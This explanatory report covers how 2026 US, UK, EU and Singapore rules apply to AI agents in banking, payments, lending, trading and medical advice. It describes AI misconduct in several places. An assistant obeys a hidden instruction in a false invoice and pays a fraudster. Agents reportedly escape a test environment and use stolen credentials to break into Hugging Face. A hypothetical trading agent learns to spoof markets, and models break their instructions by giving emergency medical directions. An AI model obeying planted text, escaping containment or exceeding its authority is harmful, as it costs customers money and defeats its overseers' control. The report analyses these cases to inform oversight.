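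If serious errors are rare, staff have to read many cases to find them. If they grade 300 cases and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. A bank that handles 100,000 disputes a year could still be making nearly 1,000 serious errors. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no serious error. A second language model could grade far more cases cheaply, but the bank would then have to validate it against human judgement, and two systems built on the same general-purpose model may miss the same mistakes. The results also go out of date if the developer updates the model that the bank rents.

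Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a task without an error is about 90% for 10 steps, about 60% for 50 steps (0.99^50), and below 1% for 500 steps. To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about one step in 5,000.

The assumption that errors are independent is a simplification. An agent may notice that a step failed and try again, so a task with an error in it can still end well. Errors also tend to cluster, since an agent that misreads a cancellation date at the third step will use the wrong date at the tenth. For the same average error rate, clustering produces more tasks with no errors, but more errors in each task that has any. A reviewer therefore can't infer an agent's reliability on whole disputes from its accuracy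 on single steps.

The best available substitute is probably to run the agent on complete practice cases, with invented customers and accounts, where the bank already knows the right answer. Some cases should contain planted instructions like the hidden line in the parent's false invoice. The bank can count how often the refund goes to the right account, the figures in the letter match the ledger, and the agent stays within its permissions. A reviewer can set a pass mark for each. The results are a much weaker guide to how the agent will treat a real customer whose complaint the practice cases don't cover.

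### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The agencies did not try to solve this problem in SR 26-2, which they issued on April 17, 2026. They narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns data into quantitative estimates. They added the word "complex" and an express exclusion for simple arithmetic and for fixed, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

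The agencies also narrowed the guidance's audience and expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It generally does not cover smaller banks, although it may be relevant to one that has many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking.

According to SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", because the guidance contains no enforceable standards. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Similarly, under an existing OCC rule, reproduced on the unofficial website CustomsMobile, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. An examiner therefore can't write that a bank broke SR 26-2, but can write that relying on an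 untested model to approve mortgages is unsound and cite SR 26-2 as an example of sound practice.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning version of the default model, is still covered. For any tool the guidance does not cover, the footnote leaves the bank to choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management and governance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the 2021 handbook booklet, including its instruction that examiners look at an AI system's function even if it was not a model.

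Because the exclusion depends on the type of technology, it can give odd results. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and give each one a probability of default. The output is a quantitative estimate that the bank can test against actual defaults, as it would with a conventional model, but SR 26-2 does not cover the language model. In Bennett Moses's scheme, this is a rule that covers too little for its purpose.

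### Two readings of the exclusion

The OCC (2026) presented the April change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. Some critics think the agencies should have increased their oversight of AI rather than reduced it. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach, after federal agencies "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance". The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

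The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". A good inventory would identify that person for each quantitative model. A bank can still keep an inventory of its agents, but SR 26-2 gives it no particular reason to.

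Others read the footnote as a pause during which banks' general duties still apply. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* advises a bank to build its controls around the risk, "not the footnote". *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from FINOS, an industry foundation for open-source software in finance, treats the exclusion as an opportunity because the agencies had promised to ask for views on AI before going further. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

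Examiners' next steps fit the idea of a pause fairly well. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by the summer the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, with questions about lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter as saying that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

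The footnote's defenders are right about the law. A bank whose agent wrongly rejects thousands of disputes can't excuse itself by pointing out that SR 26-2 did not apply, and it also has separate duties to those customers. But the critics are closer to the truth about what happens inside a bank. In 2025, a reviewer who wanted to delay a chatbot could show managers the agencies' own account of a proper validation. A reviewer who wants to delay an agent now has only general principles to show them. The bank still has a duty, but nobody can say what satisfies it, which is one kind of coverage gap.

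The old guidance had not closed that gap, because its tests were designed for numerical output. A bank that validated a chatbot as if it were a model that predicts loan defaults could produce extensive documentation and still learn little about the chatbot. There is a reasonable case for not applying outcomes analysis to text such as letters, since it can give false assurance. But the requirements for an inventory, a stated purpose and an independent reviewer work for almost any system, and the agencies could have kept them for agents while they studied the rest.

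Putting all generative AI in one excluded category also creates a risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that small classification errors by supervisors can build up over time. In its example, regulators in the early 2000s for a time treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or complicated repackaged mortgage debt. A tool that drafts internal memos and an agent that sends customers' money differ at least as much as those two kinds of debt.

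### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a more specific framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. It took the term from an executive order published in October. The name is misleading for readers who know it from AI research, where it usually means a system far more capable than any human. The OCC's definition covers even a simple chatbot and the machine-learning default model, although the framework is aimed more at generative and agentic systems because the April principles already apply to the others. The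 OCC prepared the document with the help of SI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework places even fewer legal demands on banks than SR 26-2 does. It sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Examiners also should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. However, Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework indicates what examiners may consider. Banks will presumably prepare answers to the likely questions even though the framework does not require them to.

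The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Possible consequences are a better dividing line than the one in the April footnote, because SR 26-2 would exclude the simple agent as fixed software and the advanced model as generative AI.

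The bank might begin by writing down the disputes agent's purpose. Morrison Foerster says such a document may cover what the agent should and should not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. A purpose limit is easier to check than the quality of a letter. For example, if the agent may refund only up to 200 dollars, and only to the account that paid, software can block anything else and a reviewer can test the block.

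The bank may then classify the risk using factors such as how serious the decision is for the customer, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent acts and how broad its permissions are. An agent that drafts replies for an employee to edit would rank low. An agent that rejects claims by itself should rank higher, because a wrongly refused customer may run out of time to object. The OCC also gives an example of a method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failure.

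Human oversight comes in two forms. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the agent at work and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The first form is stronger. In the earlier 50-step example, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors at each step would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and raise the chance of a faultless task from about 60% to about 95%. But approving every step takes much of the work that the agent was meant to save. Someone who approves hundreds of correct steps a day may also stop reading them closely and catch fewer than nine out of ten errors.

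The part on model risk management is more tentative. The OCC says some established principles may be "instructive" for generative and agentic systems. Banks may adapt how widely, how often and how independently they validate a system, depending on how much harm it could do, how fast it changes, whether the same input can produce different outputs, and how much it relies on an outside supplier. They may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That addresses the right problem, because a disputes agent with an excellent average could still make hundreds of serious mistakes a year. But there are no prescriptive requirements, so each bank still has to decide how many cases to grade and what error rate to accept.

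Examiners could learn from those decisions if banks reported them. In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information (a formal invitation to send comments and evidence) about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned on July 9, and the agencies had apparently not issued it by early December. They did publish a proposal in September, but it covers banks' outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) predicted guidance on AI governance, based on a risk report by the OCC. The November framework partly confirms that prediction, but its intended readers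 are examiners.

### State examiners, Britain and Singapore

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The OCC's framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises, which include most of the largest, and SR 26-2 has little relevance to banks with less than $30 billion in assets. The state playbook may therefore be the most concrete account of what an examiner will ask a small state-supervised bank that has just bought an agent. Examiners can quickly check whether a bank has a particular document, but they will have much more trouble telling from a document whether the agent decides disputes correctly.

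Britain's principles on model risk avoid the problem with the definition because they allow a model's output to be quantitative or qualitative. A letter rejecting a dispute can therefore count as model output without any argument about hidden probabilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest UK banks, has applied the principles since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

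In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Like the British principles, the guidelines would cover generative AI and agents, which the American agencies left out. A bank in London or Singapore would still have to grade its agent's letters by hand, or validate another system to grade them.

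## Who is responsible when an agent pays, trades, lends or advises?

Most financial rules apply to what a firm does, such as moving money, refusing a loan or recommending a share. They still applied after the US bank agencies left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk. But they rely on concepts such as authority, reasons and intent, and their drafters had humans in mind.

### The 600-dollar payment under US law

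The household assistant followed a hidden instruction in a false invoice and sent 600 dollars of the parent's money to a fraudster. In the United States, Regulation E largely determines whether a customer or her bank bears such a loss. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under the rules described in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body, the parent loses at most 50 dollars if the payment was unauthorized and she reports it within two days of discovering it. If she takes longer but reports it within 60 days, she loses at most 500. If the payment was authorized, she loses all 600.

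The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The car seat purchase does not meet this definition because the parent received a car seat. The definition also excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. If that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples of such a person.

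A "person" in Regulation E is a human being or an organisation, so the assistant can't be one. A bank could argue that the person is the company that runs the assistant, and that the parent gave that company access when she connected her account. It could also argue that the assistant is her tool, like a web browser, and that she initiated the payment herself. She bears the loss under either argument. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance that resolves the question.

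The outcome may depend on how the agent failed. Suppose it simply misreads a 60-dollar gas bill as 600. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that the errors a bank must resolve include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. But a bank that sent the exact sum it was told to send will answer that its transfer was correct, and the parent would have to ask the gas company to return the overpayment.

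Suppose instead that she told the assistant never to pay more than 200 dollars without asking, and it paid 600. This is close to the commentary's example of a co-worker who exceeds their authority. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin regards liability between customer and bank as largely settled, whether the third party with the credentials is a human or an AI. The customer is responsible unless she had notified the bank or the bank breached its own security procedures. Deleting the assistant's app would not be enough, because the notice has to reach the bank.

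The hijacked assistant is the hardest case. Regulation E protects a customer when a fraudster tricks her into giving up her password and then uses it. In June the fraudster got the assistant, which already had access, to make the transfer for him, and he never obtained a password. The parent can argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer without anyone's authority and that the software was only his instrument. The bank can reply that a customer who is tricked into sending money herself has no claim under Regulation E, so a customer whose agent is tricked shouldn't have one either. The parent's argument fits the purpose of the rule, but the bank's is easier to reconcile with the wording. The Consumer Bankers Association lists the compromised agent as an open question.

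The bank must prove that a transfer was authorized, which ought to help the customer. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference considered how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see only what the agent spent. Under the access-device exception, though, the bank may not need to know the customer's instructions, because proof that she connected the assistant could be enough.

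She could also bring a claim against the company that sold her the assistant, and Goodwin thinks the greater legal risk lies in such claims. But this is a poor option for recovering 600 dollars. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, partly because most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. The company might also owe her duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a "financial institution" includes anyone who issues an access device and agrees to provide transfer services. A company that issues its assistant a payment card might qualify, while one that uses the parent's existing login probably would not.

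### What the card networks promise

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to 50 dollars. The limit does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so, which is a wider exception than the one for bank transfers. Apparent authority depends on what others would reasonably believe, and an agent that presents valid card details at checkout looks authorized. No regulator has applied this test to an AI agent.

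The major card networks voluntarily go beyond the statutes by charging cardholders nothing for unauthorized payments. They are now deciding how far to extend that promise to payments made by agents. Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). By July, it was announcing live purchases by agents at European merchants (Visa, 2026). According to Chargeflow, the October 24 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action taken by the company that provides the agent. That company must get the cardholder's consent, put an expiry date on her instructions, use only criteria she has defined, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Mastercard's published principles for agent payments do not address who is liable.

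TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a vendor's newsletter, reports that neither network has a public dispute category for agents, and that the records Visa requires preserve what the agent processed but not the reasoning that led to the purchase. A cardholder whose agent misread her request therefore has to fit her complaint into categories such as "not as described". Visa's rule can't take away her rights under Regulation Z, so it mainly affects the extra protection that the networks chose to offer.

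An agent can also pay in a way that these protections don't cover. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to look for cheaper ways to pay, including stablecoins, a form of digital money whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. Federal payment law may not cover those transactions. If an agent saves the parent two dollars in fees this way, she could lose her right to a refund, and she might not know which method it had used. The association represents banks, which lose business when payments leave the card networks, but the law is unclear on this point.

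A company can avoid the argument about authority by asking the user to approve each payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and Chargeflow reports that users approve every payment with a check such as face recognition. That would probably have stopped the June payment if the parent had read the screen. OpenAI also plans pre-approved purchases, which would bring back the argument about authority.

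### The same payment in Britain

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive behind them, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way she and her bank agreed. The bank usually refunds an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

So it matters where the parent recorded her limits. If her arrangement with the bank allows the assistant to take up to 200 pounds, a payment of 600 falls outside her consent and the bank should refund it. If she gave the limit only to the assistant, the bank received what looked like a valid instruction. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation* proposes letting customers' payment apps lodge a mandate with the bank for a series of payments. Such a mandate could give the bank evidence of an agent's authority, which American banks lack.

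Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most victims of scams who made the payment themselves, up to 85,000 pounds. The scheme applies when a fraudster deceives a consumer into transferring money. In June the fraudster deceived the assistant, without the parent's knowledge. A bank could argue that neither protection covers her, because she had consented to the assistant paying bills and nobody deceived her. Giving a customer less protection because the fraudster fooled her assistant instead of her would be odd, and a small change to the definition would fix it.

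The government accepts that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents. In July 2026 it asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating to cover agents. The consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a US lender that turns down an application to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons, so that people can correct mistakes and detect discrimination. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) treats this requirement as the main legal constraint on agents in lending.

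The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is complex. In a 2023 circular it added that lenders using AI can't simply tick the closest reason on a sample form. It withdrew the 2023 circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B itself, not the circulars, and Guda and colleagues note that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B left it unchanged.

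A language model can easily write a specific reason for a decision, but the reason may not be accurate. If an agent refuses an application and writes that the applicant's income is too low, income may not have affected the decision. A lender can check by running the original application many times, then doing the same with only the income raised. If the agent refuses the original in 90 runs out of 100 and the higher-income version in 88, the stated reason is almost certainly wrong. If refusals fall to 10, income clearly matters, though the lender still has only indirect evidence about the run that produced the actual refusal.

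A traditional credit score avoids most of this difficulty, because the lender can calculate how many points the applicant lost on each factor. The safest use of a language model is therefore to let a conventional model make the decision and have the language model put the calculated reasons into plain English.

Reconstructing the reasons for a decision is harder when several agents share the work, for example when one fetches documents, another assesses them and a third combines the results. Guda and colleagues built such a system to check applicants' identities for a consumer credit product. They had to record the messages between agents, because records of each model's output did not show which document had led to which result. Their internal auditors found tool logs that nobody could match to individual cases, and an outdated policy in the document store that made the agents demand checks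 customers no longer needed. If a hidden instruction in an applicant's document changes a lending decision, the lender's notice will give the wrong reason, even if nobody discovers the attack.

This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, but the legal conclusion does not depend on it. A lender that can't reconstruct why its agent refused someone can't reliably comply with Regulation B. Unlike the bank agencies' guidance on models, Regulation B is binding and does not exclude generative AI.

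### When an answer becomes investment advice

The parent might also ask the assistant what to do with her savings. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover a newsletter publisher who gave all his readers the same impersonal advice. An assistant that explains how bond funds work resembles the newsletter, but one that reads her bank statements and tells her to sell a particular fund is much closer to an adviser.

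British law draws a similar line. General information is unregulated, but a firm generally needs authorisation if, by way of business, it uses a customer's circumstances to recommend buying or selling a particular investment. A general-purpose model can give general information in one answer and a personal recommendation in the next. Its developer can argue that it is not in the investment business, but that argument is weaker for a deployer that advertises help with savings.

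Brokers already have clear duties. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, requires each firm to run a supervision system reasonably designed to keep its staff within the rules (Rule 3110). In 2024 it told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its oversight report for 2026 creates no new duties, but it discusses agents separately. FINRA warns there that agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider restricting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must step in.

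Rule 3110 fits agents imperfectly because it is designed for people. A human broker has to pass an exam, and FINRA can bar one who repeatedly recommends unsuitable funds. FINRA can't test or bar an agent, so the responsibility stays with the firm and the employees who supervise the agent. That is reasonable, but a supervisor who used to review 20 brokers may now have to review a system that talks to 20,000 customers a day.

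### Trading without intent

Some trading offences, such as spoofing, depend on what the trader intended. Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it, usually to move the price. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban, used a program that placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Using a program was no defence because a human had designed the scheme.

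Suppose a fund tells an agent only to maximise profit, and the agent finds that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable. Nobody at the fund intended to spoof. Prosecutors would have a better case if a manager noticed the pattern and let it continue, so managers have a reason not to check the agent's trades.

Rules about controls and effects avoid this problem. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight 12 million dollars for inadequate controls on its market access, without having to show that anyone meant harm. The EU and UK market abuse regulations treat trading that gives false or misleading signals as manipulation, whatever the trader intended, although criminal prosecution generally requires more. These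 rules extend to agents much more easily than the American spoofing offence does.

### Named managers in Britain

British financial regulators rely on holding individual managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, firms must record which senior manager is responsible for each main area of the business. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Since 2023, the Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both sets of rules apply whether a clerk or an AI agent dealt with the customer.

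A British bank should therefore be able to say who is responsible for its disputes agent. It is less clear what counts as taking "reasonable steps" when nobody can fully inspect the system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see how AI developed, and said this exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority for guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much managers need to know about the systems they are responsible for. It did not ask for a separate AI statute for finance.

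The regime also does not cover specialist payment and electronic money firms, where agents are arriving fastest. The UK government has asked whether senior managers at these firms should face greater accountability, but it asked in the context of financial crime and did not mention agents.

### Reaching developers through their customers

All these duties fall on financial firms, but many banks may depend on the same developer, whose model they can't inspect. Anand and colleagues report that US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, and that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their recovery plans.

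The EU can supervise some suppliers directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical. They can then demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using the service.

The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Google also develops AI, but it is listed for its importance as a cloud supplier. Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025, but a year later the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

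Designating a developer under DORA would help with an outage or a security breach that hit many banks at once. It would do little for a customer whose claim an agent wrongly rejected, because DORA is about keeping technology secure and running, not about whether a model's answers are right.

### The attorneys general's letter to Congress

In a letter dated September 23, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked for rules that apply directly to developers, warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that New York's Letitia James led the group, which wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

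The immediate cause was a security breach, not a bank failure or payment fraud. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists the group's requests to Congress: federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents with public findings, safety decisions free of profit motives, and international cooperation on the pace of development. The group also wants Congress to let state officials enforce the federal rules and to leave state laws in place.

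These proposals address a danger that Regulation E and Rule 3110 don't, because an agent that breaks into a bank from a developer's test environment isn't making a payment for a customer or working for a broker. The proposals would not settle who bears the loss when a customer's own agent pays the wrong person. Chargeflow reports that two days after the date of the letter, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

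## When does a language model count as a medical device?

Unlike most financial rules, medical device law depends on what a product is for. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. So the same language model can be a device in one company's product but not in another's.

### The maker's purpose

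The FDA judges a product's intended use mainly from what the company says in labels and advertising, and also from how it sells the product. The household assistant's deployer promises help with errands and paperwork, so the FDA would struggle to show that the company sells a device, even though the assistant answered a parent's question about her child's fever. If the advertising also said "ask about your child's symptoms", the company's position would be much weaker, although the software would be the same. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not outweigh an advertisement that promised medical help.

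In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). According to MedTech Dive, ordinary commercial chatbots are currently outside its remit, even if many people ask them about their health.

A company whose product is a device may have to make a submission to the FDA before selling it. DataGuidance lists three routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A device of low to moderate risk with nothing comparable on the market goes through a "de novo" request. A device that resembles an existing one can use a 510(k) notification, which must show that the two are substantially equivalent. After the sale, the maker must report certain injuries and malfunctions and run a quality system.

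### The exemption for clinicians' software

In December 2016 Congress took some software out of the device definition, including some clinical decision support, meaning programs that help clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. A function escapes only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal such as a heart trace, or a signal from a diagnostic test.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
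3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

Alerts about drug interactions and lists of treatment options usually qualify for the clinical decision support exemption, according to the training organisation CITI Program. Software for patients or their families doesn't qualify, because the exemption covers only software for healthcare professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to software for patients and families.

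### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued that guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, National Law Review reported. It replaced a 2022 version, in which the FDA interpreted the condition about recommendations to mean that software must offer more than one option. Under that interpretation, software that gives a doctor a single answer directs the doctor's decision instead of supporting it.

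The FDA has not abandoned this reading, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the agency says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate", if the software meets the other conditions. The guidance gives examples of such cases but does not define them. A product that relies on this policy may still legally be a device, and the FDA could later reverse the policy. Laboratories relied on similar restraint for decades before the agency tried to end it in 2024.

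It is less clear how the FDA treats software for urgent decisions. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions did not meet the condition about recommendations. The FDA has now removed the reference to time-critical decisions, and JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that it also dropped a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the FDA will still regulate software that gives a single recommendation if, for example, it predicts the risk of a time-critical event. The FDA doesn't plan to regulate software that estimates cardiovascular risk from test results and lifestyle, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The difference is presumably how soon the doctor has to act. Urgency matters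 most for the condition about independent review, because a doctor with thirty seconds to decide can't read the sources.

National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them. Congress had not changed the statute in between.

### One dosing question, asked by a parent and by a doctor

Doctors usually set a child's dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) at 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a 12-kilogram toddler should get 120 to 180 milligrams. The assistant gave the parent an adult dosage, which can be 1,000 milligrams, more than five times the most the toddler should get.

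The exemption does not apply here because the parent is not a professional. The deployer therefore has to argue that the assistant is not a device because it has no medical purpose. Given the deployer's present advertising, that defence would probably succeed. A company that sold the same model as a fever adviser for parents could not use it.

Suppose the deployer sells a version to children's clinics for working out doses. The medical purpose is obvious, so the product needs the exemption. A doctor types in the child's age and weight and the name of the drug. There is no image or signal, the information is ordinary, and the user is a professional. If the assistant replies "180 milligrams", the new policy might not protect that single recommendation, because any dose from 120 to 180 milligrams could be appropriate. The deployer would be safer if the assistant showed the whole range.

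The assistant must also let the doctor check its reasoning. Here the doctor can easily do that by looking up the guideline and multiplying 12 by 15, but checking is much harder if the model has drawn on dozens of pages of hospital records. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that played no part in producing its answer, as with the lender's reasons for refusing a loan. A citation helps only if the doctor opens it and finds that it supports the dose.

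Device law therefore protects the person least able to check the answer only if the company advertised the assistant for medical use. Congress had good reason to trust doctors more than parents with unreviewed software. But under the intended-use test, the question of whether a general-purpose assistant is a device may never arise, and a company that is open about its product's medical uses takes on more duties than one that stays silent.

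### Can instructions keep a model within the exemption?

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether a model can be kept within the exemption by telling it to give only the kind of support the exemption allows. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for exempt software, told the models to stay within them, and asked for help with preventive care and with medical emergencies. Both models complied on preventive care. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, for instance because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction.

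Those percentages are a poor guide to current models, which follow instructions better and know more medicine than the two older models tested. The researchers also applied the 2022 guidance, so some of the emergency answers would need to be reclassified under the 2026 version. The experiment did not show that either model was legally a device, because a model's output does not establish its intended use. It did show that a company can't assume a model will follow a written instruction when a user describes an emergency. The company has to test the finished product, and test it again when the model changes.

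### The FDA's risk grid

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. Many in the field had expected draft guidance instead, and formal policy could take several months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures what the software does, from giving information without directing anyone, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting on its own. The other measures how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, advice on using hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, but advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high even though the software takes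 no action itself. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

On this grid the parent's fever question would rank fairly high, because the assistant tells her what to do and a wrong answer could injure the child. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Sending every worried parent to the emergency department would also count as a failure. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. It wants to assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information about fever can end with an instruction.

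But the grid applies only to devices, so the household assistant could rank near the top for risk and still fall outside the FDA's authority. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain when a generative function becomes a device, or how positions on the grid relate to the three existing risk classes.

### Examining software like a trainee doctor

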